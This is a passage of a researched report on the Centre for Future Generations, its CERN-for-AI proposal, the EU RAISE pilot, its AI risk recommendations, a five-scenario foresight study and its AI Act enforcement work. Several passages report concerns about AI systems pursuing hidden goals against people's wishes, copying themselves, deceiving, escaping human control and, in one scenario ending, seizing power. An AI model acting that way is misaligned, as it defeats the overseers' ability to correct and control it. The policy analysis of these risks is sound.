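The Commission launched the RAISE pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. Science|Business reported that its core was €107 million in grant calls, including a €30 million call for AI models in fields like materials science and climate change. A Commission research director described RAISE as a platform for scientists across Europe, from biologists in Copenhagen to humanities scholars in Rome. This aim differs from CFG's and suits a network better than a central laboratory.

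"Science for AI", which supports research on AI itself, is the part of the pilot closest to CFG's proposal. DevelopmentAid's tender listing, *Pilot of the “Science for AI” Pillar of RAISE*, gives this part's budget as €17 million. That would pay 34 people for a year at the salaries in CFG's estimate.

RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026, when ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) reported that the Commission was recruiting scientists to advise it. In October it launched three online platforms for information and discussion, and a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge computing power, models, data or money. The first contributors included Nvidia and Google DeepMind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). RAISE will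 therefore rely partly on the American industry that CFG wanted Europe to depend on less. Mistral, the French AI company, and the original CERN also announced that they would jointly build a large AI model for physics.

RAISE does have a working group on trustworthy AI. RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* describes the group as dealing mainly with making research that uses AI transparent, lawful and reproducible. This is useful, but very different from inventing safer kinds of AI. The Commission hopes to develop RAISE further under the EU's 2028–2034 budget, so CFG's larger version is still possible, but the pilot does not commit the EU to it.

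### Whose idea was it?

A CERN for AI was already on the EU agenda when CFG published its first report. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, had proposed a European AI research council modelled on CERN almost seven weeks earlier, on 18 July 2024. CFG's press release, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024), presented the report as a guide to making her proposal succeed.

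Others had made similar proposals before either of them. PubAffairs Bruxelles lists a long-standing plan for an "AI moonshot" from CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, and a March 2024 proposal by the Commission's science advisers for a "CERN for AI in Science". Reddel and Pataki acknowledged the earlier proposals but said these "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia". That description fits the science advisers' plan better than the others. The team's report from the same month describes proposals that would cost between €25 billion and €110 billion and commonly recommended basic research on safe and trustworthy AI.

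CFG usually claims to have influenced policy rather than to have invented the idea. It has written that InvestAI, the EU initiative that includes €20 billion for AI gigafactories, followed calls for action from itself and others. The order of events is correct, but it does not show that CFG's call made a difference. When it announced the Arq spin-out, CFG also said that official EU strategies had cited its research. Citations show that officials had read the work, which is weaker influence than changing their plans.

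Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament for whom Pataki had worked, commented on the blueprint, and CFG discussed the proposal with EU institutions and national governments. But the Commission's pilot left out the most distinctive part of CFG's version, a central laboratory with its own researchers, legal independence and enough money to build frontier models. CFG can more plausibly claim to have worked out, in more detail than the Commission had, how such a laboratory might operate and what it would cost.

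## What does it say about AI risk, and what has it done on EU AI law?

CFG has warned about catastrophic risks from technology since it was called ICFG, but its advice on AI has changed. In 2024 its researchers called for bans on some kinds of AI, and in 2025 for shared risk thresholds and better preparation. After the AI team moved to Arq in 2026, CFG turned to how much AI systems should decide without a person.

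CFG's best-documented work on EU law is commentary. It publishes a database of enforcement actions against large technology companies and a regular analysis, which it has used to criticise the Commission's plan to delay parts of the AI Act.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In its 2023 governance plan, ICFG warned that lawmakers who fell behind new technology could expose democracy, and even humanity, to an existential threat. It expected "no quick wins in the area of catastrophic and existential risk". But the plan covered emerging technologies in general, including quantum computing and climate engineering, and ICFG did not explain how AI in particular might cause a catastrophe.

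Reddel came closer to an explanation in November 2023, after governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI safety summit. In CFG's *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, he wrote that engineers design a learning process, which then produces a model made of billions of numbers. More chips and data reliably make these models more capable, but nobody has worked out how to understand them, so he expected the dangers from unexpected behaviour to grow. He welcomed the summit's call for research and proposed no new rules.

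Six months later his team went much further. Before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, asked governments to:

1. prohibit the development of "long-term planning agents" until developers can prove them safe;
2. treat every model that takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations (FLOP) to train as high-risk;
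3. prohibit the open release of models above that threshold;
4. hold AI safety summits twice a year;
5. keep those summits focused on catastrophic risks.

They used the term "long-term planning agents" for systems that carry out complicated strategies, guided partly by internal goals that their makers cannot see. They feared such a system could start acting against what people wanted. They also listed an AI arms race and large-scale misuse among the dangers that experts worry "could cause human extinction".

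The computing power threshold was more practical than the ban on planning agents. Regulators can measure computing power, few developers can afford enough to reach the threshold, and the AI Act already used the same figure. The ban would have been very hard to enforce because regulators would have struggled to tell which systems were illegal. Behrens and colleagues defined the agents partly by their hidden goals, but also wrote that existing tests could not clearly detect such goals.

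They also wanted governments to lower the threshold over time, because better algorithms need less computing power. In a note on the web version, CFG wrote that models above the threshold might turn out to be safe, which would be a reason to raise it. Both adjustments make sense, but the team did not name a body to decide which models are safe. The threshold also became outdated quickly. By an estimate CFG later used, the largest training run of 2024 took 46 times as much computing power.

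Both bans had gone by the Paris summit of February 2025. In CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, the proposals were:

- an agreement that the world needs common risk thresholds;
- interim thresholds, to be improved over time;
- shared definitions of terms such as "control" and "deception";
- national regulators by the end of 2025.

The interim thresholds would combine computing power with warning signs, such as a model's ability to copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. CFG took the approach from aviation and nuclear power, where countries agree on safety standards and national authorities enforce them. It argued that imperfect thresholds were better than none while the science was still developing.

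CFG did not explain why it dropped the bans. Perhaps it judged that the French hosts, who wanted practical results, would never accept them. Developers were also already selling coding agents, so a ban on planning agents would have threatened existing products. A threshold can still lead to a ban, but governments decide what happens when a model crosses it, so calling for thresholds is a much weaker demand.

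### Five futures for AI

*Advanced AI: Possible futures* (July 2025) is CFG's most ambitious work on what might go wrong. It has five scenarios, each with two endings, most of which fall between 2029 and 2032.

CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. The nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether China is less than a year behind the United States, and whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with a panel of experts.

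The finished scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. Progress is gradual in *Plateau* and *Big AI*. It is fast in the other three because AI does more and more of the research. CFG drew its policy lessons from the whole set, so the last column below is an inference from each story.

| Scenario | What happens | The two endings | What it implies for policy |
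|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data and money run short, and small, cheap models spread | Society adapts at a comfortable pace, or hackers strip the safeguards from an open model | Strengthen cyber-defences before capable models become public |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | European open models give users a choice, or American companies suspend services in the EU | Reduce dependence on foreign suppliers |
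| Diplomacy | Serious incidents push governments to cooperate | A treaty licenses a few developers, or the US and China limit releases while development continues | Prepare ways to check compliance before a crisis |
| Arms race | The US and China run secret state projects | War, or a fragile balance between rival blocs | Find ways to verify a pause, and protect chip supplies |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research and then most of the economy | People prosper but lose influence, or AI systems seize power | Act while people can still check what the systems do |

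The two *Diplomacy* endings are probably the most useful for a policymaker. In *The future of AI*, CFG's web version of the scenarios, the successful treaty lets companies build models up to an agreed capability limit, which member countries review every year and can raise by a large majority. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the companies, which pay a 25% tax that the members share. But the treaty comes only after researchers have found a way to detect deception inside AI models, a breakthrough that governments cannot mandate.

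In the other ending, the US and China stop companies from releasing more capable models but let them keep developing such models in private. Safety researchers in other countries then lose access to the systems they most need to study. This is a good warning about badly designed pauses, and it is more specific than anything in the Seoul recommendations.

CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* calls for more technical expertise inside government, faster ways to revise policy, and numerical forecasts. It predicts that AI will speed up its own development and concentrate power, and says the EU is particularly exposed because others control most of the infrastructure.

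The team also changed its position on open models, or at least its emphasis. In 2024 it wanted to prohibit the open release of the largest ones. A year later, CFG said open models "enable innovation and prevent power concentration", provided that society builds strong defences against misuse. Özcan was an author of both documents.

CFG claimed more in its publicity than its scenarios support. It chose not to estimate how likely any of them were, yet it listed "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" among its main findings and headlined its press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. Five scenarios that CFG selected cannot show that a business-as-usual future is impossible. Its better evidence came from events outside the scenarios, such as the language-learning company Duolingo telling managers to show that AI could not do a job before they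 hired anyone for it.

The selection also favoured bad outcomes. CFG left out the possibility of very powerful open models without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. It kept people with direct industry ties off the panel, which protected the panel from commercial interests but excluded many people who build the systems. Three of the experts it named were its own senior fellows, and two others came from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. That bias looks less serious now than it did in 2025, since AI progress has not levelled off in 2026 as it does in *Plateau*.

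Wolf (2025) summarised the project for an outside audience in *Advanced AI Futures*. CFG says that the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report referred to some of its thinking on how AI will affect work. CFG does not say that the Commission adopted the scenarios or changed a policy because of them.

### From safe AI to human control

The team's report with RAND on the geopolitics of AGI addressed Europe's weak position, a theme in several of the scenarios. According to CFG, the team modelled how AI could change Europe's strategic standing and identified the decisions that would give Europe a say in the outcome. The argument at Seoul was that the technology itself is dangerous and that some of it should no longer be built. The report also covers the danger to Europe if other powers build it first.

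The two arguments can conflict, since fear of falling behind gives governments a reason to hurry and fear of losing control of AI gives them a reason to wait. CFG tried to address both with its proposed CERN for AI, which was meant to make Europe stronger and AI safer.

In July 2025, CFG still warned that bad development could "lead to loss of control over AI systems". It cited "We Have No Science of Safe AI", an article that Janků and Reddel had written a month earlier with two outside authors. Until then, CFG had changed the remedies it proposed but largely kept its original view of the risk.

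The larger change came in 2026. Under Reddel, CFG said the programme focused on the fact that "we still don't know what 'safe AI' is". In its August 2026 profile, CFG instead said it helps policymakers "calibrate how much autonomy AI systems assume", so that people keep making the decisions that matter.

CFG has changed its subject as well as its wording. Its question about who keeps a program in check would apply even if a welfare office handed its decisions to a simple program that everybody understands. The subjects overlap, because a powerful system that acts without human approval is also harder to stop. Most of the people who worked on catastrophic risk have moved to Arq or are no longer visible at CFG, and this probably explains more of the change than any decision that they had been wrong.

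The individual leaders' views are harder to separate from the institution's. Reddel signed the Bletchley article and co-wrote the Seoul recommendations, so both reflect his own position. Lingard, introducing the annual report in July 2026, connected technology governance with defence, climate, prosperity and democracy, and did not mention catastrophe or extinction. CFG's description of the new programme is not a personal statement by Ignac. Schuurman chairs the board but wrote none of these documents, and his role does not prove that he agreed with a proposal to ban planning agents.

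### What the AI Act asks of model makers

The AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. CFG's *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation* says that after ChatGPT appeared, legislators left much of the technical detail to standards and a code of practice. The voluntary code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show it meets its duties.

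The Commission published the code in July 2025, less than a month before those duties began on 2 August. By late 2025 the code had 27 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to the autumn edition of CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). The Commission's power to fine model makers was due to begin in August 2026.

In late 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main delays would postpone rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and until August 2028 in products such as medical devices. These delays would leave the basic duties of model makers in place. The European Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, later ran a headline announcing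 a deal on the package.

### CFG on the delays and the gaps

ICFG had little time to influence the original Act, because it opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023, three months before the negotiators reached their political agreement. The code came out in 2025. The AI pages of CFG's annual report for that year list its team's work on AGI, enforcement and the CERN for AI, but don't mention any part in drafting the code. Staff could still have contributed without CFG listing it.

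CFG concluded that the Commission "ultimately sided with industry" on the delays, and that simplifying the rules in this way would weaken people's protections. Around 50 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, while 52 civil society organisations and a group of experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, urged the Commission not to delay the rules. CFG described these appeals without saying that it had joined any of them.

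CFG objected that the proposal would leave companies unsure exactly when their duties began. The Commission could bring the new dates forward once it thought technical standards were ready, and the original rules might take effect in August 2026 if the amendment was late. CFG also objected that companies could declare their own systems low-risk.

This is in tension with the AI team's position a few months earlier. In July 2025, CFG said that the Act risked being "premature" and would be difficult to amend, but when the Commission then tried to amend it, CFG objected. The positions are compatible if CFG wanted rules that could adapt as AI improved, and saw the Omnibus as a way to postpone them. But the AI team had not said which provisions it would change, so opponents of regulation could easily use its criticism to support their own case.

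By spring 2026 CFG was focusing more on what the Act leaves out. Its *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) mainly criticizes the Act for exempting military and national security uses. CFG pointed out that NATO had acquired a version of Maven, a targeting platform from the American company Palantir, and that EU countries were using it without the Act's safeguards. It argued that countries that buy such systems together can no longer treat oversight as a purely national matter.

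That argument is stronger for joint weapons projects than for intelligence work. CFG calls the national security exemption a political choice, but the EU treaties also leave national security to member states, so amending the Act might not be enough. CFG opened its case with an American strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 175 people. It acknowledged that investigators blamed human failure, so the strike shows why targeting matters but is weak evidence about AI. CFG thought lawmakers were unlikely to extend the Act to defence while the EU was trying to cut regulation.

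CFG found another gap in how EU law treats chatbots. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies when a chatbot's harmful output spreads on a large platform such as X, but not to a private conversation with a separate chatbot. The AI Act covers the model behind the chatbot but has few rules on how the service affects millions of users. CFG tentatively suggested adding duties covering these effects to the AI Act.

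In the same edition, CFG passed on reports that effective altruists had strong influence in the Commission's AI Office. Critics feared that the office would put existential risk ahead of present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The same objection applies to ICFG, which in 2024 wanted to keep the summits focused on catastrophe. CFG did not mention this earlier position, or that one of its most important donors says it believes in effective altruism. CFG's newer work on surveillance, welfare and warfare partly answers the objection.

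### The Enforcement Tracker

CFG created its tracker because passing a law does not mean anyone will apply it. Its *Enforcement initiative* page lists four laws: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on privacy, and the Digital Markets Act on competition. The database covers action by EU and national authorities against the biggest technology companies.

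CFG's *Methodology and glossary* explains how staff sort each action into official proceedings, informal steps such as requests for information, or court cases. They then record the company, service, law, alleged violation, authority, date and current status, with a link to the press release. The links make the entries easy to check, but relying on press releases means the database will tend to miss work that regulators do not announce. Ireland's digital services commissioner has said that much of the early work happens behind the scenes.

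In the spring edition of its *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), CFG counted 86 actions under the Digital Services Act, about four fifths of the total, and 20 under the other three laws combined. These figures measure activity rather than success, since a letter asking for information and a large fine each count as one action.

CFG's *Enforcement Tracker* has offered much less on the AI Act. CFG lists the Act on the tracker's front page among the laws already covered, but states in its methodology that AI Act cases will follow once enforcement starts. The methodology is more accurate for 2025, when CFG described enforcement of the Act as "mostly in a preparatory phase". In its annual report, CFG nevertheless credits the tracker with evidence of how all four laws "are actually enforced".

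CFG's commentary on the Act that year was more useful, though uneven. In spring 2025, CFG wrote that the Act had been "in full force" since February, but only its first provisions applied, including the bans on practices such as social scoring. CFG also made the fair point that regulators lacked clear criteria for identifying systemic risk, asking, for example, whether AI that amplifies posts about protests or abortion could count.

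A bigger problem will arise when the Commission starts to penalise model makers, because the tracker covers only very large platforms, very large search engines and the "gatekeepers" that the Digital Markets Act regulates. Google and Meta qualify, but a company can build a powerful general-purpose model without belonging to any of these groups. Mistral, for example, has signed the code of practice as a model maker but runs no such platform. The tracker could leave out some of the most important cases under the AI Act unless CFG widens its scope.
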